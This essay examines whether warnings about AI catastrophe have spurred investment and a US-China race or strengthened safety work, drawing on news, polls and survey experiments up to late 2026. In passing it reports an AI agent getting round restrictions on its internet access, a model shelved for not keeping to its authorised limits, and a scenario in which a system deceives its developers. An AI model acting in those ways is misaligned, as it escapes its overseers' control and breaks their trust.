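Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until its board removed him in late 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, 2026), thought that warnings about AI put investors off. In January 2026 he complained that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world (TechSpot). He argued that gloom discourages investments that could make AI safer (Windows Central, *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*). By May he accepted that the people predicting an apocalypse were trying to help, but he still expected their predictions to backfire (Ma, 2026).

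Huang had reason to dislike this kind of talk, since a slowdown would have left him with unsold chips. The fall in chipmakers' shares in September gives his fear some support. But Nvidia's revenue had grown by 65%, to $216 billion, in the financial year that ended in the month of his first complaint, so any deterrent effect the warnings had on investors and customers was small compared with whatever was attracting them to AI.

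Alarm can also endanger the people who run AI companies. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* describes a criminal complaint that accuses a 20-year-old man of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatening to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman has asked the public for a calmer debate, though the article raises the question of who made it so heated.

### What sincerity costs

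David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants governments to restrict the supply of AI chips, told Canadian members of parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call talk of extinction a corporate publicity stunt. In his testimony, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he pointed out that such concerns go back decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He believes that the companies' executives are scared of what they are building and would like somebody to stop the race, but also that they want to make a lot of money and may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

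The worry is older than these companies, so they did not invent it, but they could still be using it. Executives would be more convincing if they gave something up, though a sacrifice is good evidence only if it would be too expensive for someone who was pretending. Suppose, to use invented figures, that looking frightened brings a company publicity worth $200 million. A company that felt no fear would still accept a brief pause in training that cost it $50 million, but it would not give up a product worth $1 billion.

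OpenAI made several sacrifices in 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

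Shelving a nearly finished model would be a very expensive way to get publicity. But OpenAI would have had business reasons to do it even if its executives had never worried about extinction, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits and investigations. The pauses are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI thought these systems unsafe to train or release as they were, but much weaker evidence that its leaders feared extinction.

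Altman gave up less when he announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because of "everything happening with safety". The company had already indicated that it would probably not be ready until 2027.

Amodei's essay was a sacrifice only if he expected it to frighten investors. He and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, so a warning that reduced the price by a tenth would have cost them $15 billion on paper. If he expected the essay to attract investors, he gave up nothing. So nobody can use the essay to prove that he was sincere without knowing whether warnings repel investors, which the two sides dispute.

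Jacob Coxon's case is clearer because he had little to gain from making Anthropic's products sound powerful. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned a few days before the essay appeared. Reuters reported that he said those who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. About ten weeks later Anthropic went public, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*.

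### Revenue and Claude Code

Critics can point out that Anthropic, the company best known for its warnings, has also grown extremely fast. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the quarter when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

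But revenue in the first quarter, before the announcement, was already about four times what Anthropic had earned in the first half of 2025, and most customers could not buy Mythos Preview when it came out. Both The Paypers and Israel National News name Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, as a main reason for the growth. A programmer who saves an afternoon a week by using it will pay for it whatever she thinks of Amodei's essays. His warnings may have persuaded some managers to try Claude, but nobody can tell how many without knowing how customers heard of it.

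## Do warnings about AI push governments into a race?

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months later Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that AI offered colossal opportunities, carried threats that were hard to predict, and would make whoever led in it the ruler of the world. His remarks don't show whether the danger had anything to do with his interest in winning.

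Governments, unlike investors, can forbid a technology as well as fund it. Karnofsky feared that officials who heard AI was dangerous would decide that their own country should build it first. Testing this requires separating the reasons officials gave from the reasons commentators attributed to them. Even the reasons officials gave may not be their real ones, because hardly anyone in Washington will argue with a politician who cites China.

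### The story of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is really racing, because it may discourage the slow consultation that a widely beneficial technology needs. They warned that if the talk starts a real race, competitors have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict rises, whether or not anyone wins. If one group does win, it may hold far too much power. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers, but suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead.

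Talk of a race can start one. Suppose two governments would each rather hold back, but each will start a crash programme if it thinks the other is at least 40% likely to have one (these numbers are invented). Both put the chance at 30%, so neither starts. Then a speech about a race raises one government's estimate to 50%. It starts a programme, the other government's spies notice, and that government starts one too. A historian might later take the two programmes as evidence that the speech was correct, although neither existed when it was given.

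A warning about AI can have the same effect if its author adds that the rival is close behind, as some prominent authors do. Aschenbrenner did so in "Situational Awareness". In January 2025 Dario Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip exports, partly because they might give the United States and its allies a commanding lead. So an official who repeats both the warning and the race story is sometimes accurately repeating what one author said.

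Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, returned to the subject in 2025 with the paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The title refers to a race between the United States and China to build AI that would give the winner a decisive advantage over everyone else. Although he did not deny that the two countries compete in AI, he argued that Americans had weak evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach AGI first, and might provoke one by acting as if it existed.

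Writers disagree about whether there is an AI race, partly because they disagree about what counts as one. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies and the other between the superpowers. Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build it, but not that the Chinese government has a programme to do so. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, questions whether the race can be won, arguing that neither country can achieve true dominance.

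### Bletchley Park

Britain is the clearest example of officials becoming more cautious after a warning. In April 2023 its government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Its stated aims were to give Britain its own capabilities and to spread the use of safe models. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in a speech on why governments had to act.

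By then the taskforce was mainly studying what could go wrong with the most advanced models. Its chairman, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had published an essay in April calling for the race to "God-like AI" to slow down. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first body of its kind. Money that ministers had announced largely to strengthen British AI therefore ended up funding safety work. ChatGPT can explain why ministers created the taskforce, but it had already been out for five months when they did, so it doesn't easily explain why they later changed the taskforce's purpose. The warnings explain that change better.

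In the same speech Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and boasted of spending almost £1 billion on a supercomputer. The government had announced the supercomputer in March, before the extinction statement was published, so the statement did not prompt that investment in capabilities.

Sunak held his summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States announced its own safety institute the same week, just after President Biden had ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

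Some critics of the AI safety movement object to its influence on governments. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that governments were setting up frontier-AI taskforces and planning for hypothetical systems while laws on surveillance and labour fell behind. This criticism assumes that the warnings made officials cautious, though about the wrong things.

Officials in Washington grew more cautious about AI but still wanted the United States to compete. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, said in March 2025 that keeping the country's lead was fundamental to national security. He seems to have seen no contradiction between that goal and the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety.

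### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress but has no power to fund a programme. The first of the 32 recommendations it issued on 19 November 2024 was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority, and they wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies.

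The commissioners gave rivalry with China as their reason. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes their view that the US and China were "neck and neck" across the important new technologies. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. Their recommendations did not mention AI safety.

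Some members of the AI safety movement blamed Aschenbrenner, and by extension themselves. He had predicted a government AGI project in the essays he published that June, and important people had read them. If commissioners took their idea from him, they resembled Karnofsky's friend, because they kept the points about AI's power and the rival but dropped the chapter on losing control. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is the timing and the similarity of the ideas. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military, so he probably thought AI was important without having to read the essays.

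The recommendation also achieved little on its own. Axios (2025), which interviewed two commissioners the following February, found a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China, but Congress set up no AGI project. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. However, the mission uses AI to speed up scientific research at the national laboratories, a much smaller goal than racing to AGI. By November 2026 the commissioners had turned to supply chains. The AI chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) concerns China's attempt to control everything from silicon wafers to finished models.

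### From safety to action

Britain had called its summit the AI Safety Summit, but France called the one it held in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France and compared it to Stargate, an American data centre project that Trump had announced three weeks earlier. Macron was responding to a rival's investment and did not cite a warning about catastrophe.

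J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". His reasons were that heavy regulation could kill a young industry and that large companies that ask for safety rules may want protection from smaller competitors. The American and British governments refused to sign the final declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. Britain said the declaration was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

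Vance suspected that the warnings were a commercial trick, so he did not favor a race because he believed them. If the warnings contributed to his speech, they did so by leading other officials to write rules, which then provoked a backlash.

Many people credit the change of mood to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a cheap and very capable model, R1, on 20 January. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this sort of event, in which a rival who is close behind visibly succeeds. DeepSeek probably did make the talk in Paris more urgent. But it can't explain why Trump revoked Biden's safety order on the day R1 came out, because the Republican Party had already promised in July 2024 to revoke it.

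The British and American safety institutes survived under different names. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A month later the Trump administration published a plan called *Winning the AI Race*, but still directed the center to test powerful models for national security risks.

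### "AI 2027" and the vice-president

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, published the scenario "AI 2027" with four co-authors. In it, an American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company then finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it. The company's leaders must decide whether to stop using the system while China is only months behind. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a hostile essay from Perry World House, quotes the scenario's account of this dilemma, in which leaders think they must carry on or "catastrophically lose to China".

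The story has two endings. In "Race", they carry on, and AI kills almost everyone. In "Slowdown", they pause long enough to build systems they can understand, and humanity does extremely well.

Vance read it. The following month, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He also said he worried about AI and thought the Pope was better placed than the American government to offer moral leadership on it.

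This is the closest the public record comes to showing a senior official responding to a particular warning. When asked about danger, Vance responded with a question about a rival, as Karnofsky would have predicted. But Vance had already sided with competition in Paris, two months before the scenario came out. If reading the scenario changed his views at all, it may have made him less dismissive of safety concerns, since in February he had mocked people who worried about safety, and by May he was a little worried himself.

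Critics say that the scenario encourages racing by persuading readers that superintelligence is near and that China will do anything to get it. Its authors reply that they were making a forecast, that they do not endorse many of the actions in either ending, and that everybody dies in the ending where America races. This is a good answer to the charge that they recommended a race, but a weaker one to the charge that they might help to cause one. In the happy ending, the United States is able to pause because it is ahead and has more computing power, so a reader who already wants to win could conclude that America should build up a lead now and be careful later.

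In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus objects to the predicted dates more than to the predicted events. He believes that forecasts of imminent AGI have been badly wrong and that their influence has been harmful. AI has advanced so fast since 2025 that the first claim looks uncertain. The claim about harm doesn't depend on the first, and it fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that states race more readily when they feel certain. Forecasts of imminent AGI make officials feel there is no time for a treaty.

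### Refusals and agreements in autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Trump responded the next day. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he worried about losing the American lead over China and thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks. That month he also told a Los Angeles audience by phone that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he added that people who attacked AI were playing into the hands of those who wanted to stop it, perhaps including China.

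Less than two weeks later, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to hold regular talks about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

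*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a speech in which Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, explained the talks. He said the talks would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He made these arguments for caution while promising to keep competing for supremacy.

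The agreement came just after the warnings, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warnings led to it. Trump and Xi met three times that year, mostly about trade, and needed things to agree on. American and Chinese officials had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. The warnings may have made AI a higher priority among the possible subjects for an agreement.

Trump gave his fullest explanation on 8 November, in a television interview with Douthat. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Douthat reminded him that some heads of AI companies put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway, that the risk was less real than people said, and that the Justice Department could manage it. He had advised the head of one large company to prepare to go to prison. He also said that he did not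 mind guardrails, so long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

Trump may be dismissing the danger in these answers because he wants to race and finds it inconvenient, or he may really think the danger is small, in which case racing is a reasonable choice. In either case, the warnings did not persuade him to race, and the strongest criticism this evidence supports is that they failed to stop him.

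Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither Trump nor Xi has described how anyone would check compliance with the new agreement.

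In the same week, the American government tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites analysts who said Beijing was ready to respond to further restrictions with its own.

A different kind of warning did lead directly to a call to build more AI. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses were already using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. It feared that the Chinese models might have hidden security problems and would make the country dependent on China, as it had once depended on Huawei's telephone equipment. The first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". That is a natural response when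 the danger lies in a rival's version of a technology, but an American version would share any danger that lies in the technology itself.

### Chips and lobbyists

The American government was competing with China over AI before most of the public warnings. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Three weeks later, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November, the government restricted China's access to the chips used to train AI. The officials responsible cited weapons, military planning and surveillance.

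The safety movement had some part in this. Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre that studied how to restrict China's supply of chips and chipmaking machines, and several of its staff later worked for Biden. Supporters of the controls think they slow a dangerous race by leaving one side short of computing power, while opponents think they convinced Beijing that it had to build everything itself. Either way, the movement's influence came through grants and expert advice, and had little to do with public warnings frightening officials.

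Companies had a more obvious interest in the race, because executives who warn that America might lose it get contracts or lighter rules if officials believe them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data to AI developers and the Pentagon, published an open letter to Trump saying that America must win the AI war. The investor Marc Andreessen had already argued, in an essay against safety regulation, that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance with it. Two months after Wang's letter, OpenAI told the White House that America might lose to China unless companies could train models on copyrighted work.

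Lobbying fits the details of American policy better than fear does. Frightened officials who wanted to win would presumably have spent heavily on a state project with strict security, as the Commission proposed. Instead, the industry mostly got fewer rules and faster permits for data centres, while private companies kept paying for nearly all of the computing. But lobbyists and people who warn about AI can help each other without meaning to, because the argument that America must win the race to AGI works only on someone who believes AGI is possible. For this reason, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments".

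### Experiments on the public

An experiment could avoid much of this guesswork by giving similar people different messages. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in June 2018 as part of a survey of 2,000 American adults. Some respondents read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China in AI, some read about the risks of an arms race, some read that AI was a danger to humanity, and a control group read none of these. All then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

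On average, people mildly agreed with both proposals, and no message changed their views much. Whether someone agreed with one proposal barely predicted whether they would agree with the other. So these respondents, like Sunak, Buchanan and Bessent, did not treat caution and competition as alternatives. However, the experiment predates ChatGPT, and a paragraph in an online survey is a much weaker influence than months of briefings.

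More recent surveys measure what people want but don't test how warnings affect them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical packages of AI rules with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. People who thought AI very risky also supported regulation more strongly, whatever their political ideology. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that people who see AI mainly as a risk have more politically charged views on regulating it than those who see it mainly as an opportunity. Neither result shows that a warning would make an optimist support regulation, since cautious people may be quicker to see risks.

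Voters also differ from the officials Karnofsky worries about, because a voter who prefers international rules doesn't have to decide what to do if China breaks them. The obvious next experiment is to give national security staff a warning about losing control of AI, a report of a rival's progress, or both, then ask them to divide a budget between building AI and making it safe.

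## Has alarm about AI done more for safety or for capabilities?

By one estimate, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and related subjects. The AI industry was far larger.

| Measure | Safety side | Capabilities side |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 1,100 (2025) | About 5,300 employees at Anthropic alone (late 2026) |
| Private money | Perhaps $100 million from philanthropists (2024) | About $400 billion of capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (2025) |
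| Other income | About £66 million a year for Britain's AI Security Institute | Almost $17 billion of revenue at Anthropic (third quarter of 2026) |
| Research | About 2% of papers on AI (2017–2022) | Most of the rest |

The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because some of Anthropic's employees do safety research and Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. The 2% comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that used a broad definition of safety. But no reasonable correction would close the gap.

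The table shows how large each side is but not how much of that resulted from warnings, so it doesn't show that years of warnings have mostly helped capabilities. Similarly, airlines spend far more on flying than anyone spends on investigating crashes, but not because crash investigators attract passengers.

Measured in dollars, warnings could have done more for capabilities than for safety even if they had almost no effect on the industry. Suppose that each safety worker costs $300,000 a year, including computing (an invented figure), so that the whole field costs $330 million. That is less than 0.1% of what the four companies spent on capital projects in 2025. If warnings were responsible for even 0.1% of that spending, they brought more money to AI capabilities than the entire safety field uses.

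Proportionally, however, the safety field and capital spending grew at about the same rate. The safety field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and grew to roughly 2.7 times that size in three years. Capital spending by the same four companies rose from about $150 billion to $400 billion, also roughly 2.7 times. Both calculations are crude, and some of the apparent growth in safety work may come from better counting. But safety did not obviously fall further behind during these years, when warnings about AI were loudest.

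### Before and after the warnings

If warnings drew a lot of money to AI, investment should have risen after the most famous warnings, and by more than the products of the time can explain.

| Warning | What had already happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (July 2014) and an open letter on AI safety research (January 2015) | Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 | Musk gave $10 million for safety research, then helped to found OpenAI |
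| Open letter calling for a six-month pause (22 March 2023) | ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and GPT-4 eight days before the letter | No company paused |
| Statement on extinction (30 May 2023) | Nvidia forecast record sales on 24 May | The Bletchley Park summit |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (16 September 2025) | The largest companies were already spending at a rate of hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI on 22 September |

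The order of events in the last row is misleading. Nvidia announced its deal six days after the publication of a book arguing that nobody should build superintelligence, but companies don't negotiate a deal of that size in six days, and Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to finance one of its biggest customers.

The order of events in 2023 mostly suggests that ChatGPT, rather than alarm about AI, drove investment. Microsoft invested a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in January, two months before the pause letter. Nvidia's sales forecast on 24 May was about 50% higher than analysts had expected, and it reflected chip purchases that customers had already decided on. Stanford University's AI Index estimates that private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly in 2023, while investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold to about $25 billion. A general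 fear of AI would not explain why investors favoured the kind of product they had just tried for themselves and neglected the rest of the field.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. It considers the argument that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and that the faster pace then made more people worry.

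Musk's behaviour that spring fits this explanation. He signed the pause letter less than two weeks after incorporating xAI, so the letter can't have given him the idea of starting the company. Critics saw his signing as hypocrisy, and it may have been.

The warnings of 2023 seem to have drawn little lasting public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that very few people searched Google for "AI extinction", even after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, measured public awareness of the risk at 7% in early 2023 and 12% by mid-year. By contrast, ChatGPT had about 100 million users within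 two months of its release.

News coverage is harder to separate into stories about warnings and stories about products, because journalists often put both in one article. Roe and Perkins studied 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023, almost all published before the extinction statement, and found that they alternated between great promise and impending danger. So journalists were already writing about danger when ChatGPT was new.

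Search data can't rule out an effect on a few important people, and an attention hazard can take effect through just one rich listener. In 2014 and 2015, unlike in 2023, there was no ChatGPT to explain why a wealthy outsider would suddenly want to build general AI. Musk praised Bostrom's 2014 book, gave $10 million to safety research through the Future of Life Institute, and later gave roughly $40 million to OpenAI. He therefore gave about four times as much to a company that builds AI as to safety grants, though OpenAI did safety research too. His donations test the relative claim better than industry totals do, because the same worry clearly influenced both gifts.

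### What warnings do to opinion

Surveys taken soon after the pause letter found a lot of concern. According to the magazine Reason, almost 70% of respondents in an April 2023 YouGov poll supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the next month, 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also recently come out, so the polls don't show how much of this concern the letter caused. Experiments can measure a warning's effect, because researchers choose at random who reads it.

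The largest experiments test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people for three studies between February and June 2024. Of these, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ only in subject.

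In the first study, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised belief that AI could cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted people from such harm. There was some sign of distraction in the second study, where readers of the same headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third study did not replicate this drop. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Participants in that study also thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

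This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that this evidence doesn't show how institutions respond, and they have limited budgets and agendas. Early signs from institutions were mildly encouraging. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, more than twice its 2021 grant. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. However, foundations may take a year to decide on a grant, so these decisions could partly predate the warnings, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given if warnings of extinction had never made the news.

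Other experiments have tested whether warnings make people want regulation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes one that Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article on catastrophic AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions, and one moved from fear to hope. All three increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to be sure of. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most. It also raised the share of people who called the existential risk extremely high, from 2% to 9%. Johanna advises caution because this was her first such study and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotion, so something other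 than tone could explain the differences.

Shorter messages have less effect. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) showed some people a picture and a single sentence saying that AI might end humanity. Among them, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no message. The drop is small, but this is one of the few studies to measure directly whether a warning makes the public keener on the technology.

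Warnings may also weaken confidence in safety work. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little difference. The researchers also gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. The readers also had less faith that testing could make AI safe. This second result is shakier, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and the researchers did not compare this group with people who had read something else. If it holds up, a frightening article could lead some people to ask for a ban and others to decide that nothing can be done.

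Newcomers seem to be the easiest to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard that March. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20% of those who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares co-wrote the book. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the builder's calculation, since a warning changes little for someone who has already considered the danger.

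People may agree with a warning without caring much about it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. They also asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, four at a time, and choose the ones most and least likely to make them act. Messages about extinction came last, behind those about jobs and children. Most of the researchers work for campaign or policy groups, and the ranking doesn't measure whether the low-ranked messages persuaded anyone. But a government can safely ignore an opinion that voters hold weakly, which may be why public support for a pause in 2023 polls did not lead to one.

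Voters seem to want something more moderate anyway. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups held that summer, suggested that one argument for guardrails could appeal to conservatives and liberals alike. The argument started with present problems, then turned to the attack on Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophes.

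None of these experiments measured whether anyone became more willing to invest in an AI company or work for one. The participants were members of the public, but the absolute claim depends mostly on how engineers, founders, investors and officials respond. A warning could lower support for AI among 99 readers and inspire the hundredth to start a company, and a survey would show only the drop in support.

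### What the safety side gained

In a Bloomberg column reprinted by Financial Advisor (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died. He argued that the movement had probably peaked with the pause letter, which "got nowhere". Senators were planning generous federal support for AI research and wanted to keep America's lead over China. On this view, the warnings neither restrained the industry nor did much to help it. But Cowen also called the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures the biggest obstacle to AI development, so he evidently thought that people worried about AI still had some influence.

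The subject of a safety measure is a clue to whether it came from the warnings. Companies would have worked on reducing wrong answers and offensive remarks without the warnings, because customers complain about them, and legislators would have passed laws on deepfakes because deepfakes have victims. But in 2015 hardly anyone had a commercial or political reason to study whether a future AI would resist being switched off. Researchers and legislators who deal with loss of control over AI probably got the subject from people who had warned about it.

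The warnings clearly helped build the field of AI safety research. When Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, began to speak publicly about the danger in 2013, most of his colleagues were uninterested, and Andrew Ng, another well-known researcher, later compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2015, Musk's $10 million paid for 37 research projects. The next year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and others, described the subject in terms that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work with. Without the warnings, some of this research would still have happened later, once AI systems started to misbehave in the predicted ways, but far fewer people would have been ready to do it.

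The warnings also contributed a lot to the state testing institutes, especially the British one. In the months after the extinction statement, its purpose changed from building up national capabilities to studying AI's dangers.

In September 2025 California passed the first American state law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Its definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Legislators would not have included loss of control if they had heard only complaints about present harms such as biased hiring software. Groups from the safety movement helped draft the bill and lobbied for it, after the governor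 vetoed a stricter one the year before. New York followed in December 2025 with a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed one too.

These laws are modest. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Such a fine adds almost nothing to L, the builder's own loss in a disaster. The reporting rules may matter more, because they require companies to tell governments about accidents they would rather keep quiet. No one knows whether the rules will prevent a disaster.

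The most surprising gain is among employees of AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", two months before Amodei used nearly the same words as the title of his essay. That is about as many people as worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, though the two groups may overlap. Critics of warnings fear that capable engineers will hear only that AI is powerful. The signatories already knew that, since they were building it, and they signed even though many of them presumably own shares that would lose value if AI progress slowed.

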